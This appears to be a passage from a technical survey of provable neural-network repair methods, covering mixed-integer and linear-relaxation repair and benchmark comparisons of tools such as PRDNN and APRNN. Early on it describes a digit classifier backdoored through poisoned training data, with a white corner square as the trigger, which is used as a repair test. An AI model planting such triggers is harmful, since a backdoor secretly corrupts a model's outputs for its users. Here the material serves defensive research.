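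Usman and colleagues compute a separate repair for each class, which gives ten modified networks for ten digits. The networks can run side by side, but this slowed one classifier by a factor of about 7.8 when the repair was in a hidden layer. The tool can instead merge them into one network with the original architecture. For a hidden layer, merging averages the weight changes, and the averaged changes may not satisfy any of the constraints. Usman and colleagues therefore claim no formal guarantee and judge the repairs by test accuracy.

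The learned patterns helped only a little in tests. One test used a digit classifier trained on poisoned data, so that a white square in the corner of an image made it answer 7. Before repair, its accuracy on such images was 10.38%. Repairing a hidden layer with learned patterns raised accuracy by 1.81 percentage points, while repairing the output layer, where the constraints specify the correct class, raised it by 45.56 points.

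### Letting the solver search for the pattern

The methods of Tao and colleagues and of Usman and colleagues keep the architecture and fix activation patterns before solving for the weights. The verifier-based repair of Goldberger and colleagues also keeps the architecture, but it searches over patterns. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixed-integer solver for this search.

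They add a variable φ, which must be 0 or 1, for every ReLU unit from the repaired layer onward and for every input in the repair data. Suppose a unit's sum z is known to lie between −10 and 10, and let h be its output. One standard encoding uses four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + 10(1 − φ) and h ≤ 10φ.

If φ = 1, the constraints force h = z and require z to be at least 0. If φ = 0, they force h = 0 and require z to be at most 0. Tao and colleagues impose these same sign constraints. Setting every φ in advance from a reference point would leave only linear constraints, while a mixed-integer solver also searches for the best values of φ. The solver could therefore solve the three-point conflict without a user-supplied reference point, but its worst-case running time is exponential.

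The range of z is known only if there is a limit on how far the weights can move, so the search covers only weights within that limit. The output layer has no activation function, so the φ's disappear there and the problem becomes an ordinary quadratic program. The objective is quadratic because it includes the squared error on a sample of training data, along with the largest weight change. The squared error penalises damage to other behaviour more directly than the weight change does.

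Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, applied the method to a network that controls the ankle of a prosthetic leg. They consider decoupled repair unsuitable for robot control because of its jumps. Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units, and they used 150 samples for each repair. Repairing the last hidden layer would therefore require 4,800 φ's for the ReLU units.

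The experiments covered three requirements: a limit on the ankle angle, a limit on how fast it changes, and a rule that keeps it out of a certain range at certain thigh angles. The angle can satisfy the last rule by staying either below or above the range, and the mixed-integer program leaves this choice to the solver. For the second and third requirements, the repair problem had no solution at the output layer but did have one at a hidden layer.

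The guarantee covers only the samples in the repair data. Majd and colleagues took other samples where the original network broke a requirement and measured how many the repair corrected, averaged over 50 runs.

| Requirement | Mixed-integer repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Mean repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle limit | 99% | 98% | 97% | 233 s |
| Rate limit | 98% | 98% | 88% | 112 s |
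| Either-or rule | 93% | 76% | 72% | 480 s |

Retraining did almost equally well on the two limits, so repair's clearest advantage was on the either-or rule. A healthy volunteer walked on the prosthesis for 10 minutes with controllers repaired for the angle and rate limits, and both limits held, even for sensor readings far from the repair samples. To cover a whole region, Majd and colleagues propose alternating repair with verification. This process may not stop, but if it does, the network is safe throughout the region.

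The search limits how large a network can be repaired. In the experiments, the largest repaired layers had 256 units, and the solver took between several minutes and 10 hours. Tao and colleagues, who fix the activation patterns in advance, repaired image classifiers with up to 143.7 million parameters.

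## What if a region has too many vertices to list?

Architecture-preserving repair writes constraints at every vertex of the specified polytope. A box over an aircraft network's five inputs has only 2⁵ = 32 vertices. But if each of a digit classifier's 784 pixels can vary slightly and independently, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many for any computer to list. Decoupled repair needs all of these vertices and also those of the linear regions inside the box.

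The same box can be described with 1,568 inequalities, a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. Every bounded polytope can be described by its vertices or by inequalities, and either description can be exponentially longer than the other. For example, the images whose pixel changes add up to at most a fixed total form a polytope with 2⁷⁸⁴ faces, each of which needs an inequality. It has only 1,568 vertices, one for brightening and one for darkening each pixel by the whole amount. Converting between the descriptions can be slow even when both are short. Tao and colleagues note that nobody knows a general polynomial-time algorithm for either direction.

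Repairing a network over a region requires one change of weights that works for every input in the region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether such a change exists is in Σ₂ᵖ if the changed weights must come from a finite grid. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems about whether some choice works for every case, and it is probably larger than NP. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is among the hardest problems in the class. Repair is NP-hard even for a single input, so a polynomial-time method must miss some repairs.

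### A bound that stays linear in the weight

In place of vertices, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, use bounds on the values each unit can receive and output. Suppose an input x lies between known numbers l and u, and the solver has yet to choose its weight w. For any fixed w, the product wx is a straight line in x, so it always lies between wl and wu. Any number m that satisfies

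m ≤ wl and m ≤ wu

is therefore a lower bound on wx. Both conditions are linear in m and w, because l and u are known. An upper bound M needs M ≥ wl and M ≥ wu.

We don't need to know the sign of w before solving, because the same two inequalities give the best lower bound on wx either way. If x lies between −1 and 2, that bound is −3 when w = 3 and −6 when w = −3.

The bounds for a unit with many inputs are the sums of the bounds for its products, plus its bias. These bounds are exact for a single unit, because each input in a box can take its worst value regardless of the others. Each weight needs four inequalities, so a layer from 784 pixels to 100 units needs 313,600, plus two equations per unit. The linear program is large, but a solver can at least store it.

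### Through ReLU and the later layers

Suppose a unit's sum lies between L and U, which now depend on the unknown weights. ReLU never decreases, so the unit's output is at most max(0, U). Any H that satisfies H ≥ 0 and H ≥ U is therefore an upper bound on the output.

The lower bound is harder. The smallest output is max(0, L), so a lower bound h must satisfy h ≤ 0 or h ≤ L, and a linear program can't express "or". Tao and Thakur set h = cL, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With c = 1, the bound is exact when L is positive but too low when L is negative. With c = 0, the bound is always 0, which is exact only when L ≤ 0.

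As in fixed-pattern repair, only the biases of later layers may change, because changing their weights too would create products of unknowns. The lower bound on a sum is then the bias plus each positive weight times its input's lower bound and each negative weight times its input's upper bound. Requirements on the outputs are also written in terms of bounds, so 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 3 becomes the constraint that twice the upper bound of y₁ minus the lower bound of y₂ is at most 3.

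The user can also leave the first layers of the network unchanged. An existing verification tool then computes a box that contains every output those layers can produce for inputs in the specified polytope, and the linear program starts from that box. The size of the linear program then depends only on the layers being edited.

Tao and Thakur prove that the linear program takes polynomial time and that any solution satisfies the requirement throughout the region. They also state in their theorem that the solution is the smallest change, but their proof shows only that the requirement holds. The program minimises the change among the repairs that its bounds can certify.

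The assumptions differ from those of fixed-pattern repair as follows.

| | Fixed activation patterns | Bounds linear in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the region | List of vertices | Inequalities |
| Units inside the region | Each stays on one linear piece | Units may switch |
| Choices made in advance | Reference points | A constant c for each ReLU unit |
| Weights that may change | One layer per linear program | The first edited layer |
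| Biases that may change | That layer and later ones | That layer and later ones |
| Curved activation functions | Only on their straight parts | Tanh, sigmoid and ELU, through straight-line bounds |

### Repairs that the bounds rule out

In the running example, with x between 0.5 and 1.5, h₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and h₃ between 0 and 0.5. The output is −h₂ + h₃, so these intervals bound it between −1.5 and 0, but its true range is −1 to −0.5. The bound of −1.5 combines h₂ at x = 1.5 with h₃ at x = 0.5, which no single input can produce.

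The relaxed program can miss a repair that exists. Suppose again that the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4. Lowering the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.8 is enough, in an ordinary network as well as in a decoupled one. But if only the first-layer weights and the bias of h₃ may change, the relaxed program has no solution. To keep the output's upper bound at −0.4, h₂ must be at least 0.4 at x = 0.5, so its weight must be at least 0.8. Then h₂ varies by at least 0.8 over the interval, which puts the output's bounds at least 0.8 apart, but the specification allows only 0.4.

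If the output bias may also change, the program does find a repair. With c = 1 for h₂ and c = 0 for h₃, the smallest repair lowers the weight into h₂ to 0.4, the weight into h₃ to 2/3 and the output bias from 0 to −0.2. The total change is 1.133, compared with 0.2 for the repair the program can't certify. Fixed-pattern repair requires a total change of only 0.5. It raises the bias of h₃ from −1 to −0.5, which keeps h₃ on throughout the interval, so the slopes of h₂ and h₃ cancel and the output is a constant −0.5.

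In some cases, the relaxed program finds a smaller change than fixed-pattern repair. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x), and its output must be at most 0.9 for x between −1 and 1. The relaxed program lowers the weight from 1 to 0.9, a change of 0.1. Fixed-pattern repair has to keep the unit either on or off across the whole interval, which takes a total change of at least 1.

Cutting the region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds. In the running example, h₃ stays off on the half of the interval between 0.5 and 1, and the bounds there are exact. But cutting every side of a 784-dimensional box in half produces 2⁷⁸⁴ smaller boxes, so this helps only if few directions matter.

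Another way to reduce the loss is to keep each bound as an expression in the network's inputs for as long as possible. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem on a network with the output

y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. At the centre of this box y is 0.2, and the rule is that y must have the same sign everywhere in the box. The true minimum is −0.6. Each ReLU can output up to 14, so separate bounds give 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8, although the two units can't both reach 14 at the same input.

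Each sum z lies between −6 and 14, and in that range ReLU(z) is at most 0.7(z + 6), which gives a tighter bound. When we add this bound for the two units, the terms in x₂ cancel, and y is at least −0.96. If only the output bias could change, it would have to rise by 1.8 with separate bounds, by 0.96 with the tighter ones and by 0.6 with exact ones. The tighter bound relies on the numbers −6 and 14, which we know only because the weights before the ReLU are fixed. Tao and Thakur avoid such bounds because their method may change those weights.

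In a classifier, bounding each score separately can lose precision unnecessarily. Suppose two classes score 2x and 1.5x for x between 1 and 2. The first score is always higher, but the ranges, 2 to 4 and 1.5 to 3, overlap, so we can't prove this from the separate ranges. If the repair changes only the output layer, the difference between the scores is also linear in the weights, so the linear program can bound it directly. Here the difference is 0.5x, which is at least 0.5.

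### How did the linear relaxation perform?

Tao and Thakur ran all the comparisons below and built most of the rival methods themselves. They did not release their code, citing intellectual-property restrictions.

Their largest test used networks and safety properties from 12 of the 15 benchmarks in a 2022 verification competition. Two of the excluded benchmarks needed sigmoid units, which their program did not yet support, and the third ran out of memory. They compared their method with two others that alternated repair with verification. One repaired by gradient descent with a penalty for violations (DL2), and the other used the fixed-pattern method on counterexamples.

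| Task | Time limit | Problems | Relaxation | DL2 and verifier | Fixed patterns and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce one violated property | 10 minutes | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| Enforce all of a network's properties | 1 hour | 66 | 62 | 45 | 48 |

No single-property repair by relaxation took longer than 45 seconds. The time limit partly explains the rivals' poor results. On the ACAS Xu networks, they solved 0 and 5 of 47 problems in ten minutes, but 38 and 40 of 42 in an hour, even though the hour-long task required the repair to satisfy every property. More importantly, nobody measured accuracy in this test, because the competition supplies no data for doing so. Each weight could change by up to 10, so a repair that ruined the network's other behaviour would still have counted as a success.

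Tao and Thakur measured accuracy on two image classifiers. Each repaired network had to correctly classify 50 foggy images and every image in a small box around each one. SABR and STAPS in the table are methods for training robust networks, and Tao and Thakur also combined these methods with a verifier.

| Method | CIFAR-10: boxes repaired | Accuracy | Time | TinyImageNet: boxes repaired | Accuracy | Time |
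|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 79.24% | – | 0 | 28.85% | – |
| Relaxation | 50 | 75.25% | 88 s | 50 | 28.16% | 663 s |
| DL2 | 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.83% | 4 hours (limit) |
| SABR | 50 | 57.10% | 38 s | 50 | 20.24% | 230 s |
| STAPS | 50 | 57.38% | 15 s | 50 | 20.84% | 112 s |
| Fixed patterns | 5 | 78.96% | 20 s | 12 | 28.75% | 417 s |

The relaxation kept the most accuracy among the methods that repaired every box, but it generalized less well. On TinyImageNet it corrected 149 of 200 similar images, while the three training-based methods each corrected 190 or more.

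The boxes were also tiny. The CIFAR-10 boxes let each pixel vary by 0.5/255, half the step between brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so each box contained only one image that such a file could store. The TinyImageNet boxes let each pixel vary by one full step. In both cases the final repair changed only the last layer, so these results don't test how well the bounds pass through ReLU units after an edited layer.

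BERT, a language model used here to classify the sentiment of sentences, needed little repair. At the smaller box size, the verifier had already certified 60 of the 66 sentences. The relaxation raised this to 66 and lowered accuracy from 84.07% to 83.52%. The competing method, DL2, reduced the number of certified sentences from 60 to 52.

In the last test, Tao and Thakur trained a network to model flow in the Earth's mantle, then changed its last three layers, rather than only the output layer, to enforce conservation of mass and a boundary condition across the convex hull of the training points. On test data, the conservation error fell from 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ after ordinary training to 1.42 × 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference simulation. The network's prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

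### Later methods based on linear or quadratic programs

Ma and colleagues apply bounds to fairness. They require a classifier to give the same answer to people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender or age, and optionally by small amounts in other attributes. They first use gradient descent to make the last layer's inputs more similar within each group of such people, which guarantees nothing by itself. They then repair the last layer with a solver.

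The solver step uses linear-programming duality to handle a region without listing its vertices. Suppose the inputs h to the last layer satisfy known inequalities Dh ≤ e, and the repair needs w·h + b ≥ 0 for all of them. It is enough to find multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

Dᵀλ = −w and e·λ ≤ b,

because then w·h = −λ·(Dh) ≥ −λ·e ≥ −b. These conditions are linear in w, b and λ. Duality also guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the requirement holds on a nonempty polytope, so this step loses nothing. Fixed-pattern repair could use it too, since its constraints also concern functions that are affine over the region, but Tao and colleagues list vertices instead.

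Ma and colleagues' final step is to solve a mixed-integer program, presumably because either class is acceptable as long as the whole group gets the same one, so this step has no polynomial-time guarantee. On four datasets, their method removed 95.93% of the unfairness on average, compared with 71.44% for the best competing method. Over the whole input space, the figures were 93.16% and 72.67%. These are also the developers' own comparisons, and the gains measured beyond the repaired groups are not guaranteed.

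Two other methods let a linear program impose more kinds of requirements at individual inputs, but they don't cover regions. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) constrains how the output changes with the input. In the running example, the slope at x = 1.5 is the weight into h₃ minus the weight into h₂. When the activation pattern is fixed, such slopes are linear in one layer's weights, so a linear program can constrain them.

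They used this to control heat maps that show which parts of an image influence a classification. On 1,000 images with the classifier ResNet152, the repair met every constraint, while the fine-tuning methods met at most about 34%. Accuracy fell from 78.31% to 77.43%, and the repair took almost four hours. They also constrained how individual words in 200 sentences influence the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The repair again met every constraint, and accuracy on sentiment classification rose from 85.89% to 88.07%. They leave constraints over whole polytopes to future work.

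*WARP* (2026) repairs an inner layer of a transformer. It replaces the network with its first-order approximation in the layer's weights, solves a quadratic program, recomputes the approximation at the new weights and repeats. The constraints require a minimum margin for the right answer on the inputs to be repaired, and another margin on inputs whose answers should stay the same. The approximation isn't exact, as it would be for a decoupled network, so each step introduces some error. The guarantee for the repaired inputs depends on the process converging, and the method checks the margins on the actual network afterwards.

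## How do repaired networks perform in tests?

A repaired network meets its specification by construction, so most tests measure drawdown and generalization. Generalization is the accuracy a network gains on inputs similar to those in the specification. Both measures are given in percentage points below.

The tests compare three main tools. PRDNN, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, performs decoupled repair. APRNN, by Tao and colleagues, performs architecture-preserving repair. REASSURE, by Fu and Li, is a patching tool.

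### The networks and the data

For the photograph test, Sotoudeh and Thakur restrict SqueezeNet to nine classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy on about 500 validation images from these classes is 93.6%. The photographs used for the repair come from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of images that modern ImageNet classifiers commonly get wrong. SqueezeNet correctly classifies only 18.6% of the 752 images in these nine classes, and it labels one fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence.

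MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-C contains the same digits with fog and other corruptions. One three-layer network classifies 96.5% of the clean test digits correctly but only 19.5% of the foggy ones.

The aircraft tests use an ACAS Xu network with seven layers and 13,350 parameters. The network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, and selects one of five advisories. Researchers evaluate it against safety rules instead of labelled examples, by sampling inputs and counting how many produce outputs that obey the rules.

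### Decoupled repair against fine-tuning

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared PRDNN with two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight until the network gets all the repair inputs right. Cautious fine-tuning adjusts one layer and penalises large changes. It holds back a quarter of the repair inputs and stops when accuracy on them starts to fall. On SqueezeNet, cautious fine-tuning did almost no damage but helped very little, with accuracy on the difficult photographs never rising above 28%.

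Repair and full fine-tuning both corrected every photograph.

| Photographs | Repair, best layer: drawdown | Time | Fine-tuning, batches of 2: drawdown | Time | Fine-tuning, batches of 16: drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 min 39 s | 10.2 | 4 min 32 s | 8.2 | 9 min 24 s |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 | 12 min 20 s | 9.6 | 26 min 35 s |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 13.8 | 34 min | 11.1 | 1 h 9 min |
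| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 15.4 | 1 h 22 min | 13.4 | 2 h 33 min |

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of the ten layers separately and reported figures for the one with the least drawdown. They used the same validation images to choose the layer and to score it, which makes repair look slightly better than it is. The reported figures also leave out most of the time spent, because trying all ten layers in sequence on the 752 photographs took 4 hours 10 minutes, longer than either fine-tuning run. But with about 500 validation images, the gap between 5.3 and 13.4 points is about 40 photographs, which is probably too many for the choice of layer alone to explain.

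This test could not measure generalization, because the difficult photographs have no common feature for the network to learn. In the digit test, the common feature is fog. Each specification is a set of lines, and each line runs from a clean digit to a foggy copy of it. The network must give the correct answer everywhere along the line. Fine-tuning can't use a whole line, so Sotoudeh and Thakur gave it random points from the lines. The number of points matched the number of key points used in repair, which was 16,024 for 100 lines.

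| Method | 10 lines: drawdown | Generalization | 100 lines: drawdown | Generalization | Time for 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the middle layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 s |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |

With ten lines, repair did better than either fine-tuning run. With 100, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate raised accuracy on foggy digits to 79.5%, while repair raised it to 62.4%. Fine-tuning therefore generalized better by 17 points, with 0.8 points more drawdown, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur write that it sometimes generalizes "slightly better" with more drawdown. Repair took only 18 seconds when applied to the output layer instead, but it generalized worse and had more drawdown than this fine-tuning run.

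Fine-tuning can fail if the learning rate is too high. With 50 lines, the run at the higher rate was still near chance accuracy when it timed out after half an hour. But a successful run takes only a second or two, so it is easy to try several learning rates. On this task, the main reason to prefer repair is its proof, which covers every point on the lines.

For the aircraft network, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the network's behavior on ten planes in its input space in 21.2 seconds, of which the linear-programming solver took 7. They then tested 5,466 other inputs for which the original network's output had violated the rule and 5,466 for which it had satisfied it.

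| Method | Violations corrected | Obedient inputs that now break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 5,176 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5,250 | 650 |
| Cautious fine-tuning of either of the last two layers | 5,466 | under 1% |

Cautious fine-tuning did about as well as repair on these held-out inputs, but worse on the inputs it had trained on. The original network got only three of those wrong. It got between 10 and 50 wrong after cautious fine-tuning, and 181 wrong after full fine-tuning, even with 1,000 epochs and more than an hour of training.

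Three errors are very few to learn from. The planes had more than 150,000 key points, so the fine-tuning set was about that large, and nearly all of it was already correct. Random samples rarely hit the small areas where the network goes wrong, whereas listing the linear regions finds all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur could have given fine-tuning the same advantage by training on the key points, but the test doesn't show how well that would have worked.

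### APRNN on listed images

Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with PRDNN, REASSURE and a lookup table for repairing three classifiers on 100 foggy digits. Before repair, the classifiers labeled at most 15% of these digits correctly, and under 20% of 9,000 other foggy digits.

| Network | APRNN: drawdown | Generalization | Time | PRDNN: drawdown | Generalization | Time | REASSURE: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
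| 3 × 100 | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 s | 2.13 | 23.34 | 187 s | 490 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.72 | 19.13 | 92 s | 9.55 | 9.18 | 11 s | 1,503 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.38 | 24.69 | 372 s | 3.92 | 6.55 | 15 s | 15,356 s |

Every method corrected all 100 digits. REASSURE, like the lookup table, had no drawdown and no generalization on any network. Since a lookup table can correct the digits without drawdown, point repair is only worthwhile if it generalizes. APRNN generalized best in all three cases, but even its best network misclassified about half of the other foggy digits.

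Tao and colleagues wrote their own version of PRDNN for this comparison. They moved its Jacobian calculations to a graphics processor, so it should be no slower than the original. A bigger problem is that the tools changed different layers on two of the three networks. On the 3 × 100 network, PRDNN changed the first layer, which has 78,400 weights, and APRNN changed the second, which has 10,000. This probably explains much of the difference in time. On the 9 × 100 network, where both changed the same layer, APRNN had less than a third of PRDNN's drawdown and twice its generalization, but took eight times as long. APRNN also changes the biases of later layers, which may account for part of its advantage in drawdown and generalization.

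The choice of specification may affect the results more than the choice of tool. In the 2021 test, PRDNN gained 42.9 points on foggy digits by repairing 100 lines, apparently on the same 3 × 100 network. Neither tool gained as much from 100 separate images in Tao and colleagues' test. That test also left out fine-tuning, which had generalized best in the 2021 test.

They then repaired two much larger ImageNet classifiers, ResNet152 (60.2 million parameters) and VGG19 (143.7 million). Each repair covered 50 photographs that the network had misclassified, drawn either from Natural Adversarial Examples or from ImageNet images with artificial fog.

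| Classifier | Photographs | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | Difficult | 1.33 | – | 49 min |
| ResNet152 | Foggy | 1.32 | 19 | 44 min |
| VGG19 | Difficult | 0.72 | – | 61 min |
| VGG19 | Foggy | 0.02 | 23 | 32 min |

These drawdown figures are more reliable than the SqueezeNet ones because they come from 50,000 validation images. The generalization figures come from the same 50 photographs with lighter or heavier fog, so they don't show whether the repair helps on foggy photographs of other subjects.

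PRDNN ran out of memory on both classifiers, although the machine had 384 GB. PRDNN uses decoupled repair, which needs fewer constraints than architecture-preserving repair of the same layer, so its implementation probably caused the failure.

### APRNN on whole regions

To test repair on polytopes, Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 that the 9 × 100 network misclassified. They rotated each image to seven angles from −30 to 30 degrees and required the network to classify every blend of the seven rotated images as an 8. Each resulting polytope has only seven vertices, which makes it manageable and means it has at most six dimensions, although they call it 784-dimensional, after the number of pixels.

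PRDNN can only repair flat regions, so Tao and colleagues gave it 3,187 linear regions from triangles between the vertices. REASSURE failed to repair these regions within a day. Tao and colleagues then gave REASSURE 500 points from faulty regions and ran APRNN on the same points for comparison. They measured generalization on other foggy 8s at the same seven angles, and on the original five 8s at every whole degree.

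| Tool | Specification | Time | Drawdown | Generalization: other 8s | Generalization: same 8s, other angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | All five polytopes | 59 s | −0.07 | 61.0 | 63.5 |
| PRDNN | 3,187 flat regions | 3,834 s | −0.07 | 54.0 | 61.5 |
| APRNN | 500 points | 88 s | 0 | 48.9 | 52.3 |
| REASSURE | 500 points | 9,958 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the full polytope repair, the network correctly classified 97.5% of the other foggy 8s, up from 36.5%. PRDNN, working from a sample, came fairly close to this but left violations in the full polytopes. A network that had learned to label every foggy digit an 8 would score just as well, because both generalization sets contain only 8s and the drawdown set contains only clean digits.

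REASSURE's patches also increased the network's size from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and classifying a single image took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory. Even on the smaller 3 × 100 network, each repaired region adds 164,851 parameters to the original 89,610.

A lookup method for polytopes avoids this growth, but for each new input it has to solve linear programs to check whether the input lies in a listed polytope. Its running time therefore rises with the number of polytopes and their vertices.

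In the aircraft test, Tao and colleagues chose 24 five-dimensional boxes that contained violations. Within each box, the network had to satisfy all five safety rules and give a single advisory. They ran APRNN on the boxes and PRDNN on 1,368 points sampled from them.

| Tool | Time | Violations corrected outside the boxes | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 56 s | 100% of 169,625 | 0.60 |
| PRDNN | 848 s | 92.58% of 169,625 | 0.45 |

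PRDNN did slightly less damage. The drawdown set has 284 million points, so 0.60% is about 1.7 million points that used to satisfy the rules and now violate one.

PRDNN's time of 848 seconds is hard to explain. Sotoudeh and Thakur's original program repaired the same layer of the same network in 21 seconds, with over a hundred times as many points. The requirements were different, but the longer time may still be due more to the new implementation, or to how it encodes the single-advisory requirement, than to decoupled repair itself.

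Tao and colleagues then enforced all five rules over the whole valid input space. They divided the space into 230 boxes and each box into 120 simplices, for a total of 27,600 simplices. APRNN finished the repair in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably obeys the rules everywhere they apply. Neither PRDNN nor fine-tuning achieved this for even one rule.

They report neither drawdown nor accuracy for this repair, though both would be useful. The repaired network has one affine function per simplex. That gives it fewer linear pieces in the space the simplices cover than SyReNN found on a single ACAS Xu plane, so the repair must have simplified it a great deal. The five rules restrict only some of its advisories, so the network could obey all five and still give poor advice.

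### Where APRNN struggles

The number of vertices limits this approach. Tao and colleagues required the 3 × 100 classifier to read a foggy digit correctly while some of its pixels varied independently by up to 0.1. With 16 pixels there were 65,536 vertices, and the repair took 3 hours 40 minutes. Time was the obstacle in this test, since drawdown stayed below half a point. They also tried dividing the whole image into blocks whose pixels changed together, and reached 14 blocks in just over five hours. The worst drawdown was under one point.

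On 3 × 100 networks with a curved activation function (Hardswish or GELU), APRNN corrected every listed digit in 8 seconds or less, but the repairs did a lot of damage.

| Foggy digits repaired | Hardswish: drawdown | Generalization | GELU: drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 5.54 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 9.15 | 13.08 | 13.24 | 6.49 |
| 50 | 25.61 | 17.53 | 32.60 | 8.66 |
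| 100 | 25.28 | 25.44 | 42.21 | 13.80 |

When repaired with 100 digits, the Hardswish network lost about as much accuracy on clean digits as it gained on foggy ones, and the GELU network lost three times what it gained. The ReLU network of the same shape had a drawdown (accuracy lost on clean digits) of 1.28. A lookup table would preserve accuracy on clean digits better than the GELU repair. Tao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

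### PRDNN as tested by Fu and Li

Fu and Li compared PRDNN with REASSURE in 2021, and PRDNN did much worse than it had in Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests. The table gives the accuracy of each network after the largest repair they tried.

| Test | Layer PRDNN changed | Before repair | PRDNN | REASSURE | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 images | First | 98.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 81.9% |
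| Simplified aircraft network, 87 regions | First | 97.9% | 85.6% | 97.8% | – |
| AlexNet on ten ImageNet classes, 50 photographs | Last | 83.1% | 68.9% | 81.3% | 66.9% |

REASSURE's accuracy gain on MNIST comes from the repaired images rather than from generalization. Fu and Li took the 100 faulty images from the 10,000-image test set and then measured accuracy on that same set. Correcting those 100 images raises accuracy by exactly one point, from 98.0% to 99.0%. PRDNN's score includes the same one-point gain, so its loss on the remaining images was closer to three points than two.

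Differences in the tests and the networks may explain why the aircraft result seems to contradict Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding of zero drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested inputs from the region where the rule applies and checked whether the network still obeyed the rule. Fu and Li measured accuracy on the network's training data, which can reveal damage that the other test can't.

In Fu and Li's test on photographs, PRDNN corrected 50 images but lost 14.2 percentage points of accuracy on others. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's test on SqueezeNet, it corrected 752 and lost 5.3 points. The results don't conflict, because Fu and Li changed only the last layer, while Sotoudeh and Thakur reported the best result from ten layers. But the difference suggests that a user who picks one layer without testing others could lose much more accuracy than the 2021 table implies.

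PRDNN still did better than fine-tuning in both image tests. Full retraining did better than PRDNN, with 99.0% on MNIST and 82.1% on the photographs, but it needed the original training data and had corrected only 96% of the photographs after 100 epochs.

### Comparisons by other groups

In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE against their own tool, PatchPro. They had no part in the earlier tools, but they had an interest in PatchPro doing well. They altered MNIST digits slightly until a classifier misclassified them, then used each tool to repair up to 1,000 cases. The radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel. These are the drawdown figures for 1,000 images on two of their three networks.

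| Network | Radius | PRDNN | APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger fully connected | 0.05 | 1.9 | 28.0 |
| Larger fully connected | 0.1 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Larger fully connected | 0.3 | 23.6 | 26.3 |
| Convolutional | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 56.5 | 2.2 |

APRNN was clearly better on the convolutional network but worse on the fully connected one, so its lead over PRDNN in Tao and colleagues' tests doesn't hold for every network. The choice of layer could explain differences this large, since the best and worst layers of SqueezeNet differed by 46 points.

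Chi and colleagues report a 100% success rate for both tools on these two networks. Neither tool can handle a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, so the rate presumably covers only the altered images, not the whole neighbourhoods around them.

On the smallest network, PRDNN again succeeded every time, but APRNN's success rate was 0% with 200 or 500 images, at every radius. Drawdown in those runs was 54 to 72 points. This can't be a normal result, because any network the algorithm returns must satisfy the specification, apart from rounding error. Perhaps a linear program had no solution and Chi and colleagues scored a half-finished network. Even so, the runs show that the method can fail on a small, ordinary classifier when the list of images is long.

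PatchPro had a 100% success rate and no drawdown on all three networks. It leaves the original network unchanged, trains a separate patch for each neighbourhood, and uses a verifier to check the result. For large classifiers, it does not prove that the repair is correct.

You, Mo and colleagues (2025) were not promoting a tool of their own in their broader study, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*. They found 36 methods for correcting trained networks and tested 16 of them on five image datasets. PRDNN and APRNN are among the 36 but were not tested. The researchers excluded one method for its age and 19 because they could not replicate or adapt them, so both tools must be in the second group, even though their code is public.

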